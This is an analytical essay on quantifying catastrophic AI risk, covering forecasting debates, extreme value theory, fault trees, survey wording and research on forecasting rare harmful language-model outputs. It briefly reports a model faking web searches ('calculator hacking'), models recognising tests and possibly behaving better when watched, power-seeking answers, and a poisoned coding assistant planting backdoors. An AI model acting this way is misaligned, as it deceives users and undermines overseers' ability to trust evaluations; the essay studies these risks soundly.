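Taleb and Tetlock tried to settle this in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), where they agreed that yes-or-no bets capture real exposures poorly. They now disagree about what the paper meant. Tetlock cites it for the view that the two approaches complement each other, while Taleb says its position is "the exact opposite".

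Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied to the Covid-19 paper in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They say that superforecasting never aimed to estimate the extremes. US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that events would soon settle, and the organisers chose questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the superforecasting programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals. Tetlock and colleagues think a government can use that skill and also prepare for disasters nobody can forecast.

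They illustrate the point with approximate figures from those tournaments. A policymaker who wants to catch half of all real threats will also act on 16% of the harmless ones if she relies on superforecasters and 31% if she relies on ordinary forecasters. Forecasters should supply the accuracy, and policymakers should decide how many false alarms to accept. The figures also partly support Taleb, because the most cautious policymakers gain least from forecasters' skill. If she insists on catching 99% of real threats, she will act on 90% of the harmless ones with superforecasters and 96% with ordinary forecasters.

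Tetlock and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that precaution also relies on unstated probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous and limit their precautions to systemic risks in which harm multiplies. Tetlock and colleagues answer that someone still has to decide which stories about such harm are too unlikely to act on. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

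They concede that their methods may improve forecasts less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping. They also accept that estimating the deaths from a war between China and the United States would require forecasting the whole range of outcomes.

Taleb and colleagues replied that skill at forecasting the probability gives no information about the expected loss. That is too strong because the expected loss beyond a threshold equals the probability multiplied by the average loss when the event happens. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a US president should have done in late 2019 if warnings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Unless the warnings also pointed to a milder pandemic, the expected loss would have risen tenfold. Taleb and colleagues have a better case when they ask what anyone would do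 differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea went from 15% to 17%.

### What a single figure leaves out

Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026 set off criticism in the press and on blogs, much of which repeated Narayanan and Kapoor, though some was new. The data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that it gets its authority from the reputation of whoever states it, and that it draws attention away from harms happening now. The public AI Incident Database has recorded over 1,600 such harms, including a fraud that used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Shendruk's article also shows how easily the conditions on a figure get lost. She quotes Hubinger correctly as saying "within the next decade", then a few lines later describes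 his figure as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold objects to putting a number on the risk, because most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume that it is based on data. He thinks it is fine to warn the public and to explain how things could go wrong.

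The economist Tim Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)* that even an accurate forecast might not help. His example is a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their figures might have been perfect, but they hadn't thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Similarly, someone who knew that the probability of an AI catastrophe was 2% still wouldn't know whether to prepare for an engineered pandemic or for a system that resists shutdown. Conditional trees and written explanations partly address this objection, but a headline figure doesn't.

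Making a question precise enough to settle can cause the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%, but the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

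### Hidden numbers and wide ranges

Forecasters usually reply to these objections that people who refuse to state a probability still rely on an unstated one. This answers anyone who thinks a government can avoid probabilities altogether. It also answers part of Gold's case, since people who hear a warning without a number will supply their own. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification, because writing down a guess adds no evidence for it. It also doesn't answer Gold's complaint about borrowed authority, although experts could address that by saying plainly that the figure is a guess.

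Another reply is that a wide range can still guide a decision. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and each of the 800 million deaths counts as a loss of $1 million. The measure is worth about $1.7 trillion at the superforecasters' 2.13% and $9.6 trillion at the XPT experts' 12%. Both groups should support it if it costs $10 billion and reject it if it costs $20 trillion, and their disagreement matters only if the cost is between $1.7 trillion and $9.6 trillion.

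This is a good answer to the complaint that estimates vary too much to be useful, but a poor one if every estimate is far too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. If the true risk were one in a million, the measure would be worth only $80 million, and even the $10 billion version would be a waste.

The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the measure would cut the risk by a tenth. A second reader of their essay argued that such a reduction is harder to estimate for AI than for other dangers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and climate scientists can estimate warming without new policies. But companies make AI more controllable as part of building products that people will buy, so there is no clear "without safety work" case to compare with. LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress show how the risk changes with the speed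 of AI development, but a legislator needs to know how it would change with a particular law.

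## The case for estimating the extreme from smaller events

Risk modellers agree that a guess alone can't justify a law, so they try to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from things people can count. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such estimates for asteroid impacts. Anyone who doubts such an estimate can inspect the data and redo the calculation. The same calculation predicts how often medium-sized events should happen, so a few years of experience can prove it wrong.

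When modellers have a record of smaller events, they use extreme value theory to estimate the probability of larger ones. Without such a record, they split the route to a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. A legislator can then change the estimate for the step her law would affect and see how much the total probability changes.

### Extending a record

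Averages of many independent values tend to follow a bell curve even when the values themselves don't. Extreme value theory starts from a similar result, that under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent values tends to follow one family of curves, whatever the ordinary values look like. A hydrologist can therefore study a river's worst floods without a theory of its normal flow.

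She could divide her record into equal blocks, usually years, and keep only the largest value in each, called the block maximum. With 50 years of data, she would fit the curve to 50 numbers. If the three highest floods all came in one year, she would discard two of them.

*Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of methods for simulating rare events, also describes a more economical method, peaks over threshold, which keeps every value above some high level *u*. Write *z* for the excess, the amount by which a value passes *u*. If *u* is high enough, the excesses approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

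P(excess > z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape, ξ, sets how quickly larger excesses become rarer. The shape matters far more for catastrophes.

If the shape is negative, losses have a maximum. If it is zero, the formula becomes e^(−z/σ), and losses hundreds of times the scale practically never occur. If it is positive, the tail is heavy, and for large losses a tenfold increase in size divides the probability by about 10^(1/ξ), which is 100 for a shape of 0.5 and 10 for a shape of 1. For shapes of 1 or more, the average loss is infinite, which can't be literally true of real losses on Earth. The 80/20 pattern behind Taleb's hazard B corresponds to a shape of about 0.86.

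The threshold has to be high enough that ordinary events don't distort the fit, but low enough to leave sufficient data. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) sets it at the 90th percentile of 400 data points, which leaves 40 values. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) note in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* that a generalized Pareto tail is still generalized Pareto, with the same shape, above any higher threshold. Modellers can therefore check their choice by raising the threshold and estimating the shape again. If the estimate keeps changing, the formula doesn't yet apply.

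The method suits fields with measured losses. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) applies it to recorded economic losses and deaths from climate-related disasters in Europe, using a version for whole numbers for the deaths.

### An invented regulator

Suppose a regulator records harm from AI systems and wants to estimate the yearly rate of events costing more than $100 billion. Four events a year cost more than $10 million, and the scale is $20 million. The $100 billion level is $99.99 billion above the $10 million threshold, or 4,999.5 times the scale.

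Shape 0.5: 4 × (1 + 0.5 × 4,999.5)^(−2) = 6.4 in 10 million

Shape 1: 4 × (1 + 4,999.5)^(−1) = 8 in 10,000

With a shape of 0.5, she should expect such an event once in 1.6 million years, compared with once in 1,250 years for a shape of 1. After ten years her record will contain about 40 events, and the two shapes would produce records like these.

| Expected number of events | Shape 0.5 | Shape 1 |
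|---|---|---|
| Above $50 million, in ten years | 10 | 13 |
| Above $100 million, in ten years | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Above $1 billion, in ten years | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Above $100 billion, in one year | 0.00000064 | 0.0008 |

A forecaster who counts five events above $100 million in a decade can't tell which tail shape is right. Even seven wouldn't settle it, since a shape of 0.5 would produce seven or more in about 8% of decades by chance. A single billion-dollar event would be strong evidence for the heavier tail, so her estimate of the catastrophe's probability depends largely on whether one happened to occur.

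A real regulator would also have to estimate the shape from scratch. The usual approximation for its 95% margin of error is ±1.96(1 + ξ)/√n, where ξ is the shape and *n* is the number of events. With 40 events and an estimate of 0.75, the range runs from about 0.2 to 1.3. If the scale stays at $20 million, the yearly rate of events above $100 billion could then be anywhere from 4 in a quadrillion to one in 200. To cut the margin to ±0.25, the regulator would need nearly 190 events, or 47 years of records. Better scoring wouldn't solve this, because Taillardat and colleagues prove that even a score weighted towards extremes can give a forecast with the wrong tail almost as good a result as the true one.

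Solar storms show the same problem with real data. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, compared several estimates of the chance per decade of a storm as large as the Carrington event of 1859. David Roodman, then working for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, had fitted the tail of a distribution to recent measurements and got 0.7%, with a 95% range from almost zero to 11.9%. Simple rules based on the time since 1859 give 4.1% or 11.3%, and the highest estimate, which also counts a storm in 1921, is 17.2%. If Roodman's central figure is right, there was about an 11% chance of seeing such a storm in 165 years. Samotsvety preferred the simple rules or longer historical records to the tail fit.

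### Rare failures of language models

Unlike hydrologists, companies that make language models can produce more data by running the model again. But a company may test a model on a thousand requests and then answer billions a day after release, so a failure too rare to appear in testing could still happen daily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, used extreme value theory to forecast such failures.

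Jones and colleagues start from a request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a particular harmful answer when sent that request. Many requests that a model almost always refuses have an elicitation probability slightly above zero. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Then they extend the line to rarer requests and convert the scores back to probabilities.

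Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The straight line implies that it falls by another third with every further factor of ten, so p would be about 4.6% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. In effect, the method assumes that the shape parameter is zero on the converted scale. This removes the parameter that the regulator couldn't estimate, but the forecast's accuracy depends on that assumption.

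To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast what would happen with at least 10,000. They compared the method with a simpler one, which fits a single log-normal curve to all the requests instead of concentrating on the highest. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

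| What they forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| The highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The share of requests above a set probability, from 1,000 tests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| The chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. The extreme value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Forecasts that are too low should worry a developer more than forecasts that are too high. When Jones and colleagues forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, the average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, or about 15%.

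These are good results for a difficult task, but Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three powers of ten. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users start asking for different things.

They also mostly measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of any harmful answer. The method alters the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and weights each answer by how likely it is from the original model compared with the unsafe one. This technique, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimates also depended heavily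 on wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about one in eight million to 28% after a harmless-looking rewrite of the request.

Angell and colleagues then rewrote 309 harmful requests 25 times each and used 30% of the results to forecast the worst request among the rest. The forecasts were close, but the test was fairly easy because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and a random split leaves rewordings of the same request in both sets.

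OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates observed after release. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts by taking old ChatGPT conversations, having a new model write the next reply and counting the misbehaviour. The forecasts were generally within two to five times the real rate. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. The method counts failures without extrapolating, so it can't estimate the rates of the rarest ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

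### Records of AI incidents

A fit like the regulator's would need the size of each loss, which public records of AI incidents mostly lack. The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers nearly 1,500 incidents but rates severity from 0 to 5, as *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) explains. A 5 is worse than a 4 by an unknown factor. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96% of incidents rate as negligible or minor, which leaves few severe ones to study.

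People also underreport harm from AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm. If small losses go unreported more often than large ones, which seems likely, the tail estimated from the record will also be heavier than the true one.

### Multiplying the steps

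Meltdowns are rare, but pumps and power supplies fail often enough for engineers to know the rates, and they can use those rates to estimate the probability of a meltdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study (1975) was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure this way, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

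The study used event trees and fault trees, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends for AI too. An event tree starts from a trigger, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the disaster and traces its causes backwards. If a disaster needs three steps, A, B and C, its probability is

P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

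If several separate routes lead to the same disaster, the modeller adds their probabilities, with a small correction for overlap.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps works very well when every step can be measured. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the probability that a random prompt makes a model write an extremely long reply. They sample prompts, keep those with the longest replies, generate similar prompts and repeat the selection. If they keep a tenth each time, six rounds reach a one-in-a-million event without any round having to measure anything rarer than 10%. They needed as few as 200 runs. The estimate varied substantially with the source of the random prompts, so they warn against reading it as a rate in real use.

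These methods can still fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several on tiny models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some often found no example of the event and estimated a probability of zero, and another tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events. Researchers are still looking for better ways to allocate samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives more of them to partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

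Nobody can rerun the world from halfway to a catastrophe, so models of real harm rely on patchy records and expert opinion. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cybercrime, each with the same structure:

yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues estimated these factors without AI, then asked how AI would change them. Nine human experts answered for one risk model, and language models simulating experts answered for all nine. Expected damage rose with current AI in seven of the risk models and fell in the other two, which covered espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The researchers think the decreases were partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the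 original estimates, which removed the largest losses and so lowered the average.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their uncertainty also grew as the assumed AI became more capable, so the models' estimates are least precise for the systems that worry people most. The data are also poor, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that experts can find out which factor they disagree about.

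Errors in the steps also multiply. If a modeller overestimates each of six steps by a factor of two, her answer is 64 times too high. If her errors are independent, some cancel, and her answer is typically off by a factor of about five.

Mistakes about how the steps depend on each other can be much worse. Suppose five safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all five fail together once in 100,000 times. But suppose a single cause, such as an AI system that can defeat any software, disables all five in 1% of cases. Even if each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, the chance that all five fail is now about 1%, a thousand times higher. Bayesian networks can represent how the steps affect each other, but a complete description of five safeguards needs 31 probabilities instead of five. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts find such numbers hard to estimate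 well.

A modeller also has to think of every route to the catastrophe. If she finds four routes with a 0.1% chance each and misses one with a 2% chance, her total is 0.4% when it should be 2.4%. Omitting a route always lowers the estimate. According to *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), the nuclear industry consistently claims a much lower risk than past accidents indicate. Omitted routes may be one reason for the gap.

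Samotsvety's forecasters ran into both difficulties when they estimated the chance that various disasters would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. For volcanoes, a rough count of historical eruptions gave 1.5% to 5%. Multiplying the frequency of large eruptions by the chance of mass deaths gave 0.094% to 0.48%, 10 to 16 times lower. They trusted the second calculation more and decided their count had been too high, but they still widened the final range to 0.2% to 2%.

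For AI, one forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. He put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't, which comes to 40% overall. Five others gave figures from 1% to 35%, so showing the steps did not produce agreement. The group also gave 21% to "the unexpected", a category for everything missing from its list, and rated only war and natural pandemics as more likely.

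### Whether catastrophes are just larger accidents

Extrapolating from small events assumes that the same process produces the large ones. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* tests this assumption for nuclear power plant accidents, using property damage and the amount of radiation released. The tail fitted to damage is already extremely heavy, with a shape of 2.5, but the largest accidents still stand out from the rest, apparently because a release above a certain level turns into a runaway disaster. The paper classes them as "dragon kings", events too large to belong to the pattern of the smaller ones. The evidence is limited because the tests lose power when they use only the 20 largest accidents. If the paper is right, a modeller who fitted the tail to minor accidents would have underestimated the major ones.

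AI systems could behave the same way. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses mathematically how small fluctuations near a critical point can cause a sudden jump in a system and a heavy-tailed distribution of damage. A record from a system that has never been near such a point would contain no sign of the jump.

Shared software can also create losses that no record of separate accidents would predict. The reinsurer Gen Re imagines an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each covering up to $2 million. In a normal year about 200 customers have an incident, at an average cost of $250,000, so the insurer expects to pay $50 million. Suppose 4,000 customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone poisons its model so that it puts a hidden backdoor in their code. The insurer could owe $8 billion at once, and it could not have estimated the probability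 from ordinary claims, however many it had. Gen Re's solution is to limit the payout in the contract. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for this kind of event, the insurer loses no more than $400 million on those 4,000 customers, whatever the probability.

AI also changes faster than rivers do. The regulator needed 47 years of data to narrow down the shape, and the AI systems in such a record would be obsolete long before then. Williams and colleagues warn that if a new model's abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out, even clever sampling from those conversations will miss them. Models can also often recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of each kind of traditional test as a test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaved well only when it noticed a test,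 testing would record fewer small events than real use would produce.

The assumption could also fail in the other direction. Some LEAP panelists expect smaller disasters to prompt protective laws, which would make the tail thinner as the record grew. A heavy-tailed fit can also assign probability to losses larger than the world economy.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". Insurers usually model total losses as a random number of events, each with a random size. That requires a distribution of sizes, and for AI nobody can yet list the events that belong in it. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. The idea comes from the US government's Terrorism Risk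 Insurance Program, which asked insurers to assume that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta and estimate their losses. Insurers can do that because they know which buildings and workers they cover near the site. For AI, the underwriters would also have to estimate how likely the disaster is, and without a record they would have to rely on judgment.

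## How percentages, odds and reference points change the answer

Forecasters, scenario writers and insurers all have to turn judgments into numbers, and the form of the question can greatly change those numbers. The clearest evidence comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT.

The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the XPT's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and its experts (6% and 3%), so neither looked unusual.

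In a follow-up, the institute asked the same sample the questions in another form. It first listed ten events with their probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Public's median forecast for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after ten examples | Ratio |
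|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two sets of answers can't both express what these people believed. At 2%, extinction by AI is 6,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning, while at 1 in 30 million it is one-hundredth as likely.

The lower answers may not be more reliable, even though respondents gave them after seeing some real risks. The XPT's experts and superforecasters both put extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times higher than the public's 1 in 15 million for all causes together. The new medians are also suspiciously close to the odds of a newborn becoming president. Respondents may have looked for an example that felt about as far-fetched as extinction and then chosen slightly lower odds.

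Judging by the medians, AI's share of the extinction risk hardly changed, from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second. Perhaps respondents had a rough idea of that share but almost no idea how large the total risk was.

### Two changes at once

The follow-up changed the response format and added reference events, so it can't show which change lowered the answers. Readers of the institute's announcement proposed testing the two changes separately. One group would see the same rare events written as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, to test whether the examples alone produce tiny probabilities. Another would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100), to test whether the odds format alone does.

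Research on health risks suggests that both the numerical scale and the reference points affect probability estimates. In three experiments reported in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) asked people to estimate the probability of unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates, and showing people the probabilities of other risks did not weaken this effect. People who saw these comparison risks were less likely to grossly overestimate rare events, while their estimates for more common hazards changed less.

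The format also affects people who read a probability. *The 1-in-X Effect* found that a medical condition seems more likely and more alarming when its risk is written as "1 in 200" than as an equal ratio with larger numbers. Pighin et al. (2023) list studies in which more people wanted a lottery ticket with a "1 in 27" chance of winning than one with a "3.7%" chance, and tourists were more reluctant to visit a country where 1 in 3,811 people had Covid-19 than one where 26 in 100,000 did. If "1 in 20" sounds like a large risk, someone who wants to convey "very unlikely" has to write a much larger X. That fits the direction of the XPT result, but a difference in how people perceive one chance in 27 is unlikely to explain a factor of 750,000 by itself.

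### Whether experts would move as much

One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts had already formed a view of these risks, so the wording was less likely to change their answers. Superforecasters are more fluent in probability and should recognise that 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 are the same number.

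Both reasons are plausible, but the effect on superforecasters and experts could be smaller than the effect on the public and still be very large. A reader pointed out that asking for odds might lower the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, both smaller drops than the public's. The median for extinction by AI would then be about 1 in 260,000 among superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 among experts, and the well-known disagreement between the two groups would nearly disappear.

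XPT participants answered in percentages and still gave very small numbers when they wanted to, which is somewhat reassuring. The lowest non-zero forecast of extinction by AI before 2100 was about 1 in 100 billion, and the AI experts' forecasts for 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude. However, the public also gave small percentages, with a median of 0.001% for extinction by AI before 2030, and their forecast for 2100 still fell by a factor of 600,000.

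The obvious test is to give experts both formats. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among five topics for the institute's next tournaments. In his 2024 interview, Karger said the institute still did not know how to do this. Its researchers have since compared other response formats in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), but they used questions about continuous quantities from past tournaments, so the results are of little use for one-in-a-million events.

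### Four questions for AI researchers

The most quoted figure for what AI researchers believe, a 5% chance of extinction, comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in October 2025 that the 2024 results were coming soon. The 2023 survey took place a year after ChatGPT's release, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now. It is still useful for studying wording, because AI Impacts randomly assigned people to different questions.

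According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, every respondent divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and also answered one of three more direct questions.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Median |
|---|---|
| Long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad | 5% |
| AI causes extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% |
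| The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% |

The second and last rows, neither of which has a deadline, are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should hold much the same views.

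Rounding explains much of the contradiction. Most people answer 1%, 5% or 10% rather than 4% or 7%, so the median tends to jump between popular numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Once that share passes half, the median doubles from 5% to 10%. The means differ less, and in the expected direction, since the risk with no deadline includes the risk within 100 years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the question with no deadline, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4% for the one limited to 100 years.

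AI Impacts concludes that the 5% median is robust. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, which is a good response to the suspicion that worried researchers were keener to take part. But all four questions asked for percentages, so the agreement between their answers is no evidence that researchers would give a similar answer in odds.

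Critics of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) think that many respondents consider extinction by AI possible but extremely unlikely, and write 5% because it is a small number by everyday standards. The FAQ lists this as a common objection and gives 0.01% and 0.000001% as examples of what such people might really mean. The objection is hard to dismiss because the survey took about 15 minutes and asked for "current best guesses".

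In the AI Impacts survey, 59% of researchers who thought bad outcomes likelier than good ones still gave at least 5% to an extremely good outcome, and 48% of the optimists gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one. Some surely had definite reasons, but others may have put a few percent on every outcome they couldn't rule out. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random quarter of its next sample to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage.

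AI researchers' forecasts of dates depend on the form of the question. Half of the 2023 sample gave the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task within a set number of years. The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks, and Grace and her co-authors could not explain the gap.

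Organisers can also change what a number means when they report it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticised the institute for presenting answers to a LEAP question as probabilities of slow or rapid progress. The question had asked what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that AI had followed each scenario. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Someone certain of that figure would give rapid progress almost no chance of being the most popular choice. The institute has since corrected the wording of its report.

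### Rounding and zeros

Rounding matters much more below 1% than near 50%. A forecaster who believes 48% and writes 50% is off by a factor of about 1.04. One who believes 0.1% and writes 1% is off by a factor of ten, and if she writes 0%, she is saying the event is impossible. Two people who both believe 0.4% could report 0% and 1%, and a reader would think they disagreed about whether the event is possible.

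Most of the medians from LEAP's latest risk survey are also round: 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Suppose panelists choose whichever of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% is closest to their belief in proportional terms. Then "1%" covers beliefs from about 0.7% to 1.4%, and "5%" covers beliefs from about 3.2% to 7.1%. The reported fivefold rise in risk by 2050, from 1% under slow AI progress to 5% under rapid progress, could therefore reflect a rise in believed risk of between just over twofold and tenfold.

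Barbara Mellers and Jeffrey Friedman studied precision in geopolitical forecasting. Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that verbal phrases and scales with too few categories make forecasts less accurate, especially those of the most accurate forecasters. Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events such as mass atrocities. Mass atrocities are still far more common than extinctions, so their findings support letting forecasters write 0.3% but don't show whether anyone can tell 0.003% from 0.0003%.

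Some surveys force people to round by offering only ranges as answers. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares used the AI Impacts wording at a public event about Soares's book on the extinction threat from AI, but replaced the blank space with seven ranges, the lowest of which was "Under 5%". They coded that answer as 2.5%, so someone who believed the risk was one in a million would be counted in the average at 25,000 times their estimate. This made little difference for this audience, whose median was 50% before the talk, but it would distort a survey of sceptics.

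Seven of the 163 XPT forecasts of extinction by AI before 2100 were exactly zero, and six of the seven came from superforecasters. Given their training, the superforecasters probably meant that the risk was too small to bother with, not that extinction by AI was logically impossible. Among the other 156 forecasts, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

### Pooling small probabilities

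With a spread that wide, the method of combining the answers can matter as much as the answers. Organisers usually choose between the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The geometric mean multiplies the odds from all *n* forecasters, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back:

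odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

Suppose five forecasters give 0.0001% (one in a million), 0.01%, 0.5%, 5% and 30%. The first row of the table shows the three summaries, and each later row changes one answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 7.1% | 0.5% | 0.16% |
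| Lowest answer becomes one in a billion | 7.1% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| Lowest answer becomes zero | 7.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Middle answer becomes 1% | 7.2% | 1% | 0.19% |
| Highest answer becomes 60% | 13.1% | 0.5% | 0.21% |

The same five people's forecasts can produce a headline figure of 7% or 0.2%, depending on how their answers are combined. The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried forecaster. The geometric mean responds to everyone, including the most sceptical, but a single zero makes the result zero whatever the other four people answered. An organiser can drop the zeros, which discards the most sceptical people, or replace them with a small number, which makes the result depend on the number chosen. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, but it doubles if the middle forecaster rounds 0.5% up to 1%.

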